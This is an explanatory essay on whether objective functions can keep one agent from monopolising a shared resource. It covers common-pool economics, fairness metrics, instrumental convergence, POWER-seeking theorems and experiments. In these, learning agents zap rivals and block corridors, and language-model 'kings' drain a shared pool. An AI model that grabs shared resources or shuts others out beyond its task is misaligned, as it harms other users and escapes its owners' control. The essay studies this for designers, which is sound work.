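# Can an objective function stop one agent from monopolising a shared resource?

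## What does it mean to monopolise a shared resource, and where can an objective act?

A shared resource is a stock that several agents can draw on, where each unit one agent takes is no longer available to the others. Economists call it a common-pool resource. Fisheries, pastures and groundwater basins are the usual examples, but computing time and a company's prepaid budget for an online service behave similarly. An agent here is anything that chooses its actions to score well on some function of what happens, such as a firm, a program that learns by trial and error, or a language model using software tools to complete a task. One agent may end up with nearly all of the stock, or with control over who else gets any. Can the people who write the agents' objective functions prevent this by writing them well?

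In her Nobel lecture *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), the political economist Elinor Ostrom sorted goods by how much one person's use reduces what is left for others, which she called subtractability, and by how hard it is to keep people out. Both properties come in degrees, and a common-pool resource scores high on both. A private good such as food or a car is just as subtractable, but its owner can easily exclude others.

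A shared resource can stop being shared even if the stock itself doesn't change. *The Ostroms and the contestable nature of goods* (2020) stresses that a good's excludability depends on the technology and institutions of the day. Once a pasture is fenced or an online service requires a password, whoever controls access has something close to private property.

### Several agents, one stock

Researchers often model this setting as a Markov game. The world is in some state (how much stock remains, where everyone stands). All the agents act, their joint action and the state fix the odds of the next state, and each agent receives a reward of its own. In the version that Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, used, every agent *i* tries to learn a policy, a rule from what it observes to what it does, that maximises

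$$V^i = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \, r^i(s_t, \vec{a}_t)\right]$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at time *t*, $\vec{a}_t$ is the list of everybody's actions, $r^i$ is agent *i*'s reward, and $\gamma$ is a discount slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At 0.99, the default in that work, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. The index *i* means that each agent has its own reward function. Nothing in the mathematics ties one agent's function to another's, but each function depends on everyone's actions. The reward is selfish if $r^i$ counts only what agent *i* collects for itself.

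Each agent's result depends on what the others do, so an agent generally has no policy that is best regardless of the others' policies. The standard solution concept is the Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one per agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own.

A small game shows how bad such an equilibrium can be. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, had four language-model agents draw on a pool of 120 dollars. In the basic version each may take up to 30 dollars a round, in steps of 3. An agent's payoff for the round is a third of what it took plus a quarter of what everyone left in the pool. Consider one round by itself:

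- If nobody takes anything, each agent earns 30.
- If one agent breaks ranks and takes 30, it earns 10 + 22.5 = 32.5, and the other three drop to 22.5.
- Every 3 dollars taken bring the taker 1 and cost it 0.75, whatever the others do. So all four take the maximum, the pool empties, and each earns 10.

That last outcome is the Nash equilibrium, though all four agents would prefer the one in which nobody took anything. Perolat and colleagues call such an equilibrium socially deficient. Borah's full game runs for up to twelve rounds, and what is left in the pool doubles between rounds, up to the cap of 120. This gives the agents a reason to hold back that they would not have in a single round.

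### Depletion, unequal use and control

In this equilibrium the agents deplete the stock but end up exactly equal, so nobody has monopolised it. Depletion and monopoly are different failures, though they are easy to confuse because both involve somebody taking too much.

An example from Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, helps to distinguish them. An organisation gives a team of agents a fixed pool of API credits that resets every day. The credits are a prepaid allowance for calls to a software service. Say there are four agents and 100 credits.

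Reid and colleagues describe the case of depletion. No single agent has an incentive to save credits, so each spends freely, the credits run out well before the reset, and every task stalls, including those of agents that used the service modestly.

An agent monopolises a shared resource when the other agents' work has to wait for whatever it leaves over. Unequal use can be harmless. If one agent spends 70 credits and the others spend 10 each, the first may have the biggest job, and the others may have had all the credits they needed.

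An agent can control a shared resource by excluding others, even if it uses little of the resource itself. Suppose one agent changes the password to the account, or floods the request queue so that the other agents' calls time out. The pool of credits may stay nearly full, but the others can use only what the first agent lets through.

Exclusion means keeping other agents away from a resource, whether or not the excluding agent consumes it. An agent monopolises a shared resource when it holds, or controls access to, so much of the resource that the others depend on what that agent leaves them.

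A monopoly can be good for the resource. When Perolat and colleagues gave one of twelve agents in a simulated orchard the power to shut the others out, it kept its own patch healthy while the rest stripped the remainder of the map. This fits ordinary economics, since an owner has reason to look after a harvest that nobody else can take. Borah found the opposite in a "king" game, where three agents take their share first and a fourth, the king, then sees what is left and may take any or all of it. Across eleven models, the larger the fraction the king took, the sooner the pool collapsed (a correlation of −0.86). With the small model GPT-4o-mini in every role, the king took about 96% of the remainder and the pool lasted a single round.

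The difference probably arises because the king can take from the stock but can't exclude others from it. If he spares any stock, the other three can draw on it before he can in the next round, so he has less reason than an owner would to spare it. Whether a monopolist conserves or destroys the resource thus seems to depend on what kind of control it has, and evidence about one failure can't replace evidence about the other.

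### Putting a number on it

The measure that turns up most often in this literature is the equality metric, which Perolat and colleagues defined for their orchard game:

$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |R_i - R_j|}{2N\sum_{i} R_i}$$

$R_i$ is agent *i*'s return, its total reward over a run, and *N* is the number of agents. The fraction is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. Equal returns give *E* = 1.

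The lowest possible *E*, reached when one agent holds everything, is 1/*N*, not 0. Suppose one of four agents holds all 100 units. It differs from each of the other three by 100, and the double sum counts each pair twice, so the numerator is 600. The denominator is 2 × 4 × 100 = 800, which gives a Gini coefficient of 0.75 and an *E* of 0.25. The minimum is 0.2 for five agents and about 0.08 for twelve, so a score of 0.3 is close to a complete takeover in a group of four but much further from one in a group of twelve.

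| Returns of four agents | *E* | Largest single share |
|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 1 | 25% |
| 70, 10, 10, 10 | 0.55 | 70% |
| 47.5, 47.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 0.55 | 47.5% |
| 100, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 100% |

The two middle rows have the same *E* score, even though they describe different distributions. In one, a single agent has seven times as much as any other agent; in the other, two agents have equal shares, far larger than everyone else's. Anyone studying monopoly rather than inequality therefore has to report the largest single share alongside *E*.

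The metric also doesn't account for scale. Returns of 7, 1, 1 and 1 score 0.55 as well, and the four agents who emptied Borah's pool for 10 each score a perfect 1. If nobody collects anything, the formula divides by zero, which is why *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) adds a small constant to the denominator. It also reports average resources and the fraction of cooperators alongside the Gini coefficient, so that equally low returns are not mistaken for success. Readers should also check whether a high score means equal or unequal returns, because papers can label the metric differently. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the same formula for five language-model agents and calls it "inequality", although 1 still means equal.

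*E* also depends on what $R_i$ measures. If the king takes 60 dollars every round and the other three take nothing, the remaining 60 doubles to 120, so he can do this for all twelve rounds. He earns 20 + 15 = 35 a round and the others earn 15 each, because Borah's payoffs include an equal share of whatever stays in the pool. *E* is 0.81 when calculated from payoffs, which looks fairly egalitarian, but 0.25 when calculated from takings, because the king took all the money that was taken. Borah also reports the leader's extraction rate (the fraction of the remainder that the dominant agent takes) alongside payoff equality, and counts over-use separately for leader and subordinates because total over-use does not show who is responsible.

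None of these figures measures control that an agent has but hasn't yet used. Borah shows runs with GPT-4o and o3 in which the pool survived to the final round. In these runs, the king took very little in the early rounds and a large share only in the last one. For most of the game, a table of takings would have shown him as a modest user, even though the stock available to the other three each round depended on what he had chosen to leave.

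### Where a designer can act

An objective specification is the written function that designers build, train or instruct an agent or group of agents to maximise. It is a formula for a learning agent and often a paragraph of instructions for a language-model agent. Designers can intervene in three places.

The most direct place for an objective to act is the agent's own reward, $r^i$ in the Markov game. A designer can add a term to it, cap it, or make it depend on what others get. For a language-model agent, the counterpart is a sentence in its instructions, and Reid and colleagues list an explicit sustainability goal in the agent's specification among their possible controls. An owner can change its own agent's reward or instructions without asking anyone.

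A joint objective is a single function of all the agents' results, and the designer optimises the whole group for it. This requires authority over all the agents, or at least over the stock. In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024), the authority is over the stock, because a trained allocator decides how much of a common pool to offer each player. The researchers tried giving the allocator a "Gini loss", a penalty on unequal surplus with an adjustable weight. As they raised the weight, they found a trade-off between lowering the Gini coefficient and maximising the surplus. In one comparison, a rule of equal offers sustained the pool for only 32 rounds on average, against 105 for proportional offers and 271 for the trained allocator, though the spread around these averages was very wide.

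A transfer is a payment, tax, subsidy or contract term that someone adds to the agents' payoffs. It changes which actions benefit the agents without changing their aims, and it requires someone who can collect it. One example is a price on each unit drawn from the pool. Perolat and colleagues describe another, from some laboratory experiments with human subjects, in which a participant could pay a fee to fine another participant.

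Pricing needs to be separated from quotas and rationing when the question is about objectives, though grouping them, as Reid and colleagues do, makes sense for someone running a system. A hard quota changes which actions are available, and a lock on the password changes who can reach the stock, but neither changes what any agent is trying to maximise. Such controls may well work better than a clever reward, but if a quota stops the monopoly, we can't credit the objective.

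### Three tests

"Does this objective prevent a monopoly?" hides several questions, and a proposal can do well on one and badly on another.

We can work out mathematically, without an experiment, whether the optimum of the written objective excludes a monopoly. We find the highest-scoring outcomes and check whether one agent holds or controls nearly everything in any of them. An instruction to keep Borah's pool at 120 dollars between rounds fails this test, because the king who takes 60 every round satisfies it completely. A function of returns alone fails less obviously, because one agent may control access to the stock while letting returns stay equal for as long as it likes.

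Only observing the agents' behaviour can show whether they pursue the objective as written. Training on a reward yields a policy, but nothing guarantees that the policy maximises the reward. With language models, the weak point is interpretation. Reid and colleagues use the term "specification-execution gap" for the difference between what someone meant by an instruction and how the agent interprets it while running. They warn that an agent may overlook sustainability entirely if nobody mentions it, and that even an agent with an explicit goal may balance present extraction against future stock differently than its owner intended.

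An objective that restrains one agent may not protect the resource from agents that lack it. Agents that share a resource often have different owners, and a designer can rarely write everyone's function. Reid and colleagues warn that an organisation that configures its agents to respect a shared resource will soon find others out-extracting them. Borah's payoffs show how much a single exception can matter. When three agents take nothing and one selfish agent can take up to 30 dollars, the three earn 22.5 each in one round and the selfish agent earns 32.5. If the selfish agent has the king's right to take whatever is left, its best move in that round is to take all 120. It then earns 40, the three restrained agents earn nothing, and *E* is 0.25, the lowest value possible with four agents.

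## Why does an agent with an ordinary goal end up controlling a shared resource?

In Borah's king game, the payoff counts dollars, so the king has a direct reason to take them. But most goals that people give to agents don't mention a shared resource. A company might ask an agent to test some software or write a market report without mentioning the API credits it will spend on the work. The agent still has a reason to take credits, because they let it do more testing or research.

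An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps achieve other goals. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that highly capable AI systems would share several instrumental goals, including acquiring resources, almost regardless of what they were designed to do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised this into the instrumental convergence thesis. If the thesis is right, an agent will usually have a reason to acquire the shared resource even if its designer leaves that resource out of the objective.

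### Taking what the goal never mentions

The argument stayed informal until Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built a small mathematical model of it. They divide the world into regions, each of which is in some state. A single agent holds a pool of resources. At every time step it decides how much of the pool to commit to each region and what to do there. Some actions are open to it only if it commits enough. Actions can use resources up, and they can also produce new ones. When the agent stops, its score is

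$$U(s) = \sum_i U_i(s_i)$$

where $s_i$ is the final state of region *i* and $U_i$ is how much that state is worth to the agent. The agent is indifferent to a region if $U_i$ gives the same number whatever happens there. Will it leave such a region alone?

An objective function usually won't stop an agent from taking over a shared resource. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the term "cheap lunch" for a series of actions that replaces all the resources it uses and yields extra. Their example is making solar panels, which takes energy at first but later returns more. Suppose an agent values nothing in region *i*, and let *u* be the best score it can reach in all the other regions without outside resources. If a cheap lunch in region *i* would supply the resources for a plan that scores higher than *u* in those other regions, then every optimal strategy takes resources from region *i*. A strategy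 that leaves the region alone can't be optimal, because the agent could strip it without losing anything it values and score higher elsewhere.

Making the agent care somewhat about the region helps only a little. If $\Delta u_i$ is the difference between the best and the worst that region *i* can contribute to the score, the agent still takes from the region whenever the proceeds would lift its score elsewhere above $u + \Delta u_i$. Adding a small term for the health of the shared resource therefore protects the resource only up to the size of that term.

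A toy example called the Bit Universe shows the arithmetic. Each region is a row of 0s, 1s and Xs, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 to gain one unit of energy, which permanently turns that symbol into an X. It can also use one unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1. Its score is the number of 1s in the regions it cares about. Suppose there are two regions, a workshop that reads 0000 and a commons that reads 1011, and the agent cares only about the workshop.

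- If the agent leaves the commons alone, it has to burn part of the workshop for energy. The best it can do is burn two 0s and flip the other two, for a score of 2.
- If it burns the whole commons, it has four units of energy. It flips every 0 in the workshop and scores 4.

More generally, Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal strategy burns all of the commons or all but one symbol, as long as the other regions contain at least as many 0s as the commons has symbols. This condition ensures that there is enough unfinished work elsewhere to use the energy. If the workshop had only one 0 left, one burnt symbol would provide enough energy for it, and the agent would have no reason either to burn or to spare the remaining three.

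Giving the agent the goal of having 1s in the commons doesn't protect other users of the commons. The agent then burns or sets to 1 nearly every symbol there, so a neighbour who prefers the pattern 1011 still loses it.

Some critics expect capable agents to trade and cooperate, since both are also useful for many goals. The agent in the model does trade, but only while trading brings in more than taking by force would. Its neighbours therefore depend on their bargaining position for protection, not on the agent's objective.

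The model leaves out most of what makes a shared resource contested. Its agent finds the best strategy without effort, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede no real system can do, and other agents are only a part of the environment whose behaviour it can predict. It also acts in every region at once, so stripping the commons takes no time away from the workshop. A real agent that tries to take a pool of credits spends time on it and may provoke the others. So the model shows why an agent would have a use for the resource, but it doesn't show whether the agent would get it or keep it.

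### A number for being well placed

The Bit Universe is about consumption, but an agent can also monopolise a resource by controlling access to it. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, offer a measure that covers this. POWER, which they write in capitals to separate it from the everyday word, is the average value an agent could attain from a state over many possible reward functions:

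$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[ V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s) \right]$$

To compute it for a state *s*, we draw a reward function *R* from some distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and work out $V^*_R$, the highest discounted total reward an agent could collect starting from *s*. We subtract $R(s)$, the reward for being in *s*, because the agent can't change that. Then we average over many draws. The fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as the discount $\gamma$ approaches 1.

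Suppose the reward of every state is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck forever in one state has a POWER of 1/2, the average draw. If it can settle in either of two states, it picks the better one, and its POWER is 2/3. With three states to choose from, its POWER is 3/4. So even when we don't know an agent's goal, we can expect extra options to help it, though each adds less than the one before.

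Turner and colleagues prove that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. Their theorems concern a single agent, however, and provide little evidence about whether keeping its options open reduces anyone else's.

Jacob Stavrianos, in a project supervised by Turner, extended the definition to several players. A player's POWER becomes the highest reward it could expect given how the others play, averaged over the goals it might have. He proved that in constant-sum games, where the players' rewards always add up to the same total, their combined POWER is lowest exactly when they are in a Nash equilibrium. In chess, for example, two beginners both have the power to win because either could beat the other by playing well, while two excellent players leave each other no mistakes to exploit. As the players improve, POWER becomes scarce,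 and one player's gain tends to be another's loss.

A fixed daily pool of API credits comes close to a constant-sum game if the agents spend every credit and value them equally. A fishery doesn't, because fish left in the water breed and everyone can end up with more.

### Two agents in a maze

Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, measured POWER for two agents in a maze of 31 cells. Agent H stands for a human and Agent A for a powerful AI. Harris first trained Agent H on many randomly drawn reward functions. He then froze what Agent H had learned and trained Agent A against it, again on many random reward functions. Agent A could therefore adapt to Agent H, but Agent H could not adapt in return. Harris meant this to represent an AI that learns much faster than people do.

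The two agents' goals were drawn independently, so knowing one would tell you nothing about the other. In the basic version, the agents could stand in the same cell, so neither could block the other. You might therefore expect what is good for one agent to be unrelated to what is good for the other.

Harris computed both agents' POWER for all 961 combinations of positions and found that positions that gave Agent A more POWER tended to give Agent H less. Agent H had the most POWER when it stood at a junction and Agent A stood at a dead end, and had less when Agent A stood at a junction. Agent A's POWER depended on its own position and hardly at all on Agent H.

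Part of this conflict comes from how Harris set up the rewards. Each agent's reward depends on both agents' positions, so every step Agent A takes changes what the cells are worth to Agent H. If Agent H's reward depended only on its own position, Agent A would make no difference to it, because Agent H can walk straight through Agent A. Still, the assumption isn't strange for this subject, since a shared resource also ties the agents' results together.

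Harris then barred the agents from occupying the same cell, which left 930 combinations. The outcome depended on how far ahead the agents looked, which the discount $\gamma$ controls.

When short-sighted agents stood in adjacent cells, both now had less room to move and therefore less POWER. On average, both had reason to keep their distance, so the negative correlation became weaker but didn't disappear.

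The same rule made far-sighted agents more opposed than before. Agent A's POWER peaked when Agent H was in a dead-end corridor and Agent A was close enough to reach the exit and block it. Agent H's POWER was much lower in those cells. Agent A had more POWER there because it could shut Agent H in, not because it had any special interest in the corridor. It could exclude Agent H without consuming anything.

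Blocking became advantageous rather abruptly as Harris raised the discount factor. If that holds more widely, someone who tests a system only on short tasks could see agents avoiding each other and wrongly conclude that they would do the same on longer ones.

Harris describes the results as existence proofs that rest on anecdotal examples, and he mentions that they changed a good deal with the policy he assumed for Agent A while Agent H was learning. High POWER at the mouth of the corridor means that the position would be valuable for an average goal, but he didn't count how often an agent with a particular goal goes there and blocks the way.

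Aligning the two agents' goals reduced the conflict in his experiments, and giving them identical goals removed it. But Li and Dennis (2023) warn in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* that power can concentrate even among cooperative agents if they are trained only on their task reward.

### Useful does not mean pursued

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends part of the instrumental convergence thesis and shows where it stops helping us predict what an agent will do. Tarsney treats an agent's power as the range of probabilities it can give to different outcomes. He proves that if one position offers everything another does and something more, an agent with a randomly drawn goal is more likely to choose the first. But real choices nearly always open some possibilities and close others, so they rarely meet this condition.

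In a version of his example with four possible outcomes, a "veto" position lets the agent rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. A "boost" position lets it make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others, so that outcome has a probability of 1/2 and the others 1/6 each.

| What the agent wants | Chance of success with the veto | Chance of success with the boost |
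|---|---|---|
| To avoid one bad outcome | 1 | 5/6 |
| To get one good outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers the veto, while one that is hard to please prefers the boost, so neither position is simply more powerful. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of agents whose goals we don't know. Something similar may well apply to a shared budget. An agent with a modest task might prefer a guaranteed allowance to competing for the whole pool, while one with an open-ended task might prefer to compete.

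He thinks the prediction is firmer when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, and weaker in a world of many strong agents, where trying to seize power is risky and rules out other things the agent might enjoy. A single pool behind a single password seems closer to the first case, at least for power over that pool.

Agents can also have power without taking it from each other. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza together, all so meek that they would go along with any topping somebody suggested. Each of them therefore has absolute power over the pizza. He expects rivalry once people want different things and won't defer, but leaves the formal question open. A shared resource involves at least some rivalry by definition. Meekness could still prevent a fight over it, and a designer might try to build meekness into an objective.

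Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, is more sceptical. He criticises the argument that AI systems will disempower humanity because power is useful to them. He points out that something can be useful for many goals without many agents pursuing it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

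Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal policies tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment", which is the claim that matters for a shared resource. Thorstad also objects that their theorems don't establish this. An agent doesn't necessarily have to take everyone else's options to keep its own open, and he cites an argument that disempowering others could even close off options, since it leaves fewer agents to interact with.

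Thorstad also objects to the counting behind the theorems, which show that more ways of shuffling the rewards among the states favour the position with more options. He replaces the state in which an agent is switched off with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. By the same counting, most reward functions would now favour going to Dreamland and staying there. If a defender of the theorems accepts this, the danger looks easy to fix. If the defender replies that a sensible agent would see the states in Dreamland as much the same, then the number of options was never a good guide to behaviour. Thorstad adds that an agent acts on the values that training gave it, whatever a shuffled version of those values would have favoured.

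These objections are strong against the claim Thorstad is attacking, which is about permanent control over humanity. The case here probably doesn't require an agent to seek global power, since an agent can drain a team's budget simply because more credits would help with its task. The bank example does carry over, which is good news for designers, because an agent whose objective gives enough weight to other people's results can leave a useful resource alone. The theorems hold for most reward functions, but a designer chooses a particular one, which can be an exception.

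Training an agent on a reward also doesn't necessarily produce a policy that maximises it. Turner has since added a warning to Stavrianos's write-up that treating a reward function as the agent's goal is a misconception, so theorems about optimal policies can't replace experiments with trained agents.

### Twelve agents in an orchard

Perolat and colleagues put twelve learning agents in a grid world with apple trees and rewarded each only for the apples it collected itself. An apple grows back only if there are others nearby. The chance depends on how many apples hang within two squares of the empty spot:

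| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait if nothing changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Forever |
| 1 or 2 | 1% | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 5% | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 10% | 10 steps |

A lightly picked patch therefore recovers quickly, a heavily picked one recovers slowly, and a bare one stays bare until the game resets after about a thousand steps. Agents can move, turn, stand still or fire a beam that removes any agent it hits from the game for 25 steps. A hit doesn't directly change the shooter's or the target's reward, but the shooter spends time aiming and the target can't pick while it is out of the game.

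Each agent had its own small neural network, learned by trial and error, and could not communicate or make agreements with the others. The network estimated how much future reward each action would bring, and the agent usually took the action with the highest estimate but sometimes took a random one. When Perolat and colleagues let one agent learn alone on a small map, it learned to keep the trees productive and came close to the best possible harvest.

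With all twelve agents on an open map, training went through three phases. In the first, which Perolat and colleagues call naivety and which lasted about 900 games, the agents at first wandered at random and picked whatever apples they ran into. They slowly learned to head for dense clusters of apples. They also learned not to use the beam, which gained them nothing while apples were plentiful. The orchard stayed healthy through each game.

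The agents then became so good at picking apples that the trees had no time to recover. About 500 steps into a game, no apples were left and none could grow back. At the low point, the agents collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.

After roughly 1,500 games the results began to improve again, in the phase that Perolat and colleagues call maturity. The agents learned that when apples are scarce, hitting a rival with the beam leaves more for the shooter. Over time, they fired even when apples were more and more plentiful. The total harvest recovered to slightly above its starting level, and the stock lasted the whole game. Agents that are out of the game can't pick apples, so the shooting had reduced the number of agents harvesting. In a comparison run without the beam, the agents often exhausted the orchard before the game ended.

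These agents received no reward for hitting each other. The beam was valuable to them only because it secured apples, much as the commons in the Bit Universe is valuable only for its energy. But these agents learned to use the beam by trial and error, with networks far too simple for elaborate planning, so the result is harder to dismiss as an artefact of assuming a perfect optimiser.

Joel Leibo, a co-author of the orchard work, and four colleagues studied scarcity more directly in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017). In their two-player game Gathering, players collect apples and can use a beam to temporarily remove each other from play. Agents trained with scarce apples became more aggressive than agents trained with plentiful apples. Together with the orchard work, this suggests that a selfish reward may look harmless while there is enough for everyone.

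### The owner and the stock

Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of the twelve agents to see whether it could learn to hold territory. In one run, the armed agent kept its own patch healthy while the others stripped the rest of the map. Across repeated runs, the armed agents moved within a smaller area than the unarmed ones and collected more apples.

At the start of a game, the armed agent guarded less than half of the orchard, and the other eleven agents had the rest. As they exhausted their part, the guarded patch made up more and more of what was still alive. One agent can thus come to control nearly all of a resource without expanding, if it excludes the others from one part and they deplete the rest. Depletion and monopoly are different failures, but here depletion contributed to monopoly.

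It also means that a designer can't rely on a sustainability goal to prevent a takeover. Perolat and colleagues measure sustainability by the average time at which agents collect their rewards, reasoning that a group that strips the orchard gets all its apples early. Suppose a game lasts 1,000 steps and agents pick at a steady pace. If they exhaust the orchard by step 500, the average apple is picked at step 250. If twelve agents share it carefully to the end, the average is step 500. If one agent drives out the other eleven and picks carefully by itself, its average is also step 500. The formula is undefined for agents that never collect anything, so if the designer leaves them out, the monopoly scores as well as careful sharing.

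Rewarding the size of the remaining stock has the same problem, since one careful owner can keep the stock as high as twelve careful neighbours can. Training might even arrive at single ownership before sharing, because careful sharing requires all twelve agents to hold back, whereas in these experiments a single agent with a beam was enough to protect a patch. An objective that rewards sustainability alone may therefore favour a monopolist. This doesn't justify letting one agent take charge in general, since the king in Borah's game shows that not every monopolist is a good steward.

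The armed agent had an advantage that the experimenters handed to it. Perolat and colleagues next gave the beam to all twelve and changed the land instead. They built four maps:

- one with walled regions that each had a single entrance
- one with the same kind of regions, but with apples packed more closely in the top left corner, where they therefore grew back faster
- one with two additional entrances to each region
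- one with no interior walls

Inequality rose when agents could more easily keep others out of a region. The agent that did best in the first 1,000 games was followed through the rest of training to see whether it stayed ahead. Where regions had several entrances or no walls, it had no lasting advantage. On the single-entrance map with equal land, the first agent to learn to guard a region took far more than the others for a long time, but they eventually caught up. On the map with one especially productive corner, the others never caught up.

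Perolat and colleagues don't test why the lead lasted only on that map. A plausible explanation is that on equal land a latecomer can learn to guard another region that is just as good, but that map has only one best corner, and whoever holds it can use the beam to keep it. All twelve agents had the same selfish reward and the same abilities on all these maps, so a designer who compared only the reward functions could not have told which map would produce a lasting winner.

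### What each agent should do, and what would be best for the group

Perhaps the agents had learned badly, and a cleverer agent would have seen that peace brings a higher return. To check, Perolat and colleagues reduced the conflict to a choice between two ready-made policies, one that uses the beam and one that doesn't. They ran groups with every mix of the two and recorded the average return for each type.

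Late in training (after 3,000 games), agents that used the beam did better than agents that didn't, whatever the mix of the two. An agent that wants more apples should therefore always use the beam. The only Nash equilibrium is for every agent to use it, so using it was not a mistake that more intelligence would correct.

The group's average return, however, was highest when seven agents did not use the beam. Once five agents had given up the beam, each further agent that did so raised the returns of those still using it and lowered the returns of those that had already given it up. In that range, changing a single agent's reward so that it gave up the beam would mostly benefit the agents still using it.

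The best mix for the group still included some agents using the beam, presumably because the orchard can't support twelve efficient pickers at once. A designer who optimised the group's average return, with only these two policies to choose from, would keep some agents using the beam, and those agents would go on collecting more than the rest.

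## Does rewarding the whole group's result rule out a monopoly?

The most obvious way to reward a group is to add up or average its agents' results. This can favour a monopoly, because neither a total nor an average depends on who gets what. In the orchard, the group's average return was highest when some agents kept using the beam and collected more than the rest.

Suppose a designer has 12 units of computing time to divide among three agents. Agent A turns each unit into 3 points of useful work, B into 2 and C into 1. If the designer maximises the group's total, A gets all 12 units and the group scores 36. Moving one unit from A to C would lower the total by 2. A's monopoly is the only optimum of the objective as written, so it isn't the result of a loophole or a failure of training.

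If all three agents were equally productive, every division that used up the units would produce the same total, so the objective would give no reason to avoid a monopoly. Rewarding the total discourages a monopoly only if each extra unit helps an agent less than the last, for example because the agent has nearly finished its work.

Rewarding the group's total does help against depletion. A selfish agent that strips a patch of trees loses only the apples it would have picked later, but an agent rewarded for the group's total also loses reward for the apples others would have picked.

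### Giving more weight to the worse-off

Alpha-fairness is a family of joint objectives in which one number, alpha, sets how strongly gains to the worse-off count. Network engineers use it to share out bandwidth. It first converts each agent's result *z* into

$$U_\alpha(z) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{z^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha} & \text{if } \alpha \neq 1 \\ \ln z & \text{if } \alpha = 1 \end{cases}$$

and then adds up the converted results. An extra point for an agent that already has *z* points counts for $z^{-\alpha}$. At alpha = 0 every point counts the same, which gives the plain total. At alpha = 1 an extra point for an agent with 4 points counts three times as much as one for an agent with 12.

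The case alpha = 1 is also called the Nash product, because maximising a sum of logarithms is the same as maximising the product of the results. John Nash proposed it for bargaining, and it is different from the Nash equilibrium. As alpha grows without limit, the objective approaches max-min, which considers only the worst-off agent and maximises that agent's result.

We can work out how each version divides the 12 units. Let $v_i$ be the points that agent *i* gets from one unit and $x_i$ the number of units it receives. At the best division, moving a sliver of computing time from one agent to another can't raise the score. One more unit brings agent *i* $v_i$ points, each of which counts for $(v_i x_i)^{-\alpha}$, so

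$$v_i \,(v_i x_i)^{-\alpha}$$

must be the same for every agent. Solving for $x_i$ gives

$$x_i \propto v_i^{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}$$

At alpha = 0.5 the exponent is 1, so the agents receive units in proportion to their productivity, 3 : 2 : 1. At alpha = 1 the exponent is 0, so they receive equal shares. Above 1 the exponent is negative, and the least productive agent receives the most.

| Objective | Units to A, B, C | Points for A, B, C | Total points | Largest share of units |
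|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain total | 12, 0, 0 | 36, 0, 0 | 36 | 100% |
| Alpha = 0.5 | 6, 4, 2 | 18, 8, 2 | 28 | 50% |
| Alpha = 1 (Nash product) | 4, 4, 4 | 12, 8, 4 | 24 | 33% |
| Alpha = 2 | 3.0, 3.7, 5.3 | 9.1, 7.4, 5.3 | 21.8 | 44% |
| Max-min | 2.2, 3.3, 6.5 | 6.5 each | 19.6 | 55% |

Any alpha above 0 guarantees each of these agents something, because the value of an extra point in the objective grows without limit as an agent's score approaches zero. But this doesn't cap any agent's share. At alpha = 0.1, agent A gets 97% of the units and C gets about 0.0006 of a unit. Even alpha = 0.5 allows a near-monopoly if the agents differ enough. With productivities of 98, 1 and 1, the first agent gets 98% of the units. Raising alpha to 0.9 reduces its share to about 45%.

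A very high alpha has the opposite problem. Suppose the productivities are 98, 98 and 1. Max-min gives 98% of the units to the least productive agent, because it needs that many to match the other two agents' points. All three score 11.76 points, so the equality metric calculated from points is a perfect 1, even though one agent holds almost the whole stock. Whether this is objectionable depends on why we wanted to prevent a monopoly. The other two agents do as well as the third, but anyone worried about a single agent holding all the computing time still has reason to worry.

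In this example, the Nash product (alpha = 1) avoids both problems but reduces the group's output by a third. Its allocation also doesn't depend on the scale we use to score each agent's work. If we score C's work at 10 points per unit instead of 1, C's share rises from 2 units to 8 with alpha = 0.5, but everyone still gets 4 units with alpha = 1.

However, the Nash product's equal division depends on the agents having no other source of points. Suppose each agent also gets 12 points from work that doesn't use the shared computing time, and the designer counts those too. The Nash product then gives A 7 units, B 5 and C none. If each agent gets 72 or more points from other work, A gets all 12 units. The agents' scores are then far enough from zero that the logarithm is nearly a straight line across them, so the objective behaves much like a plain total. A designer who wants the equal division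 should count only the points each agent gets from the shared resource.

### Weighting agents by rank

The generalised Gini function instead gives each agent a weight according to its rank. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation*, define it as

$$F(\mathbf{z}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, z_{(i)}, \qquad w_1 \geq w_2 \geq \dots \geq w_n$$

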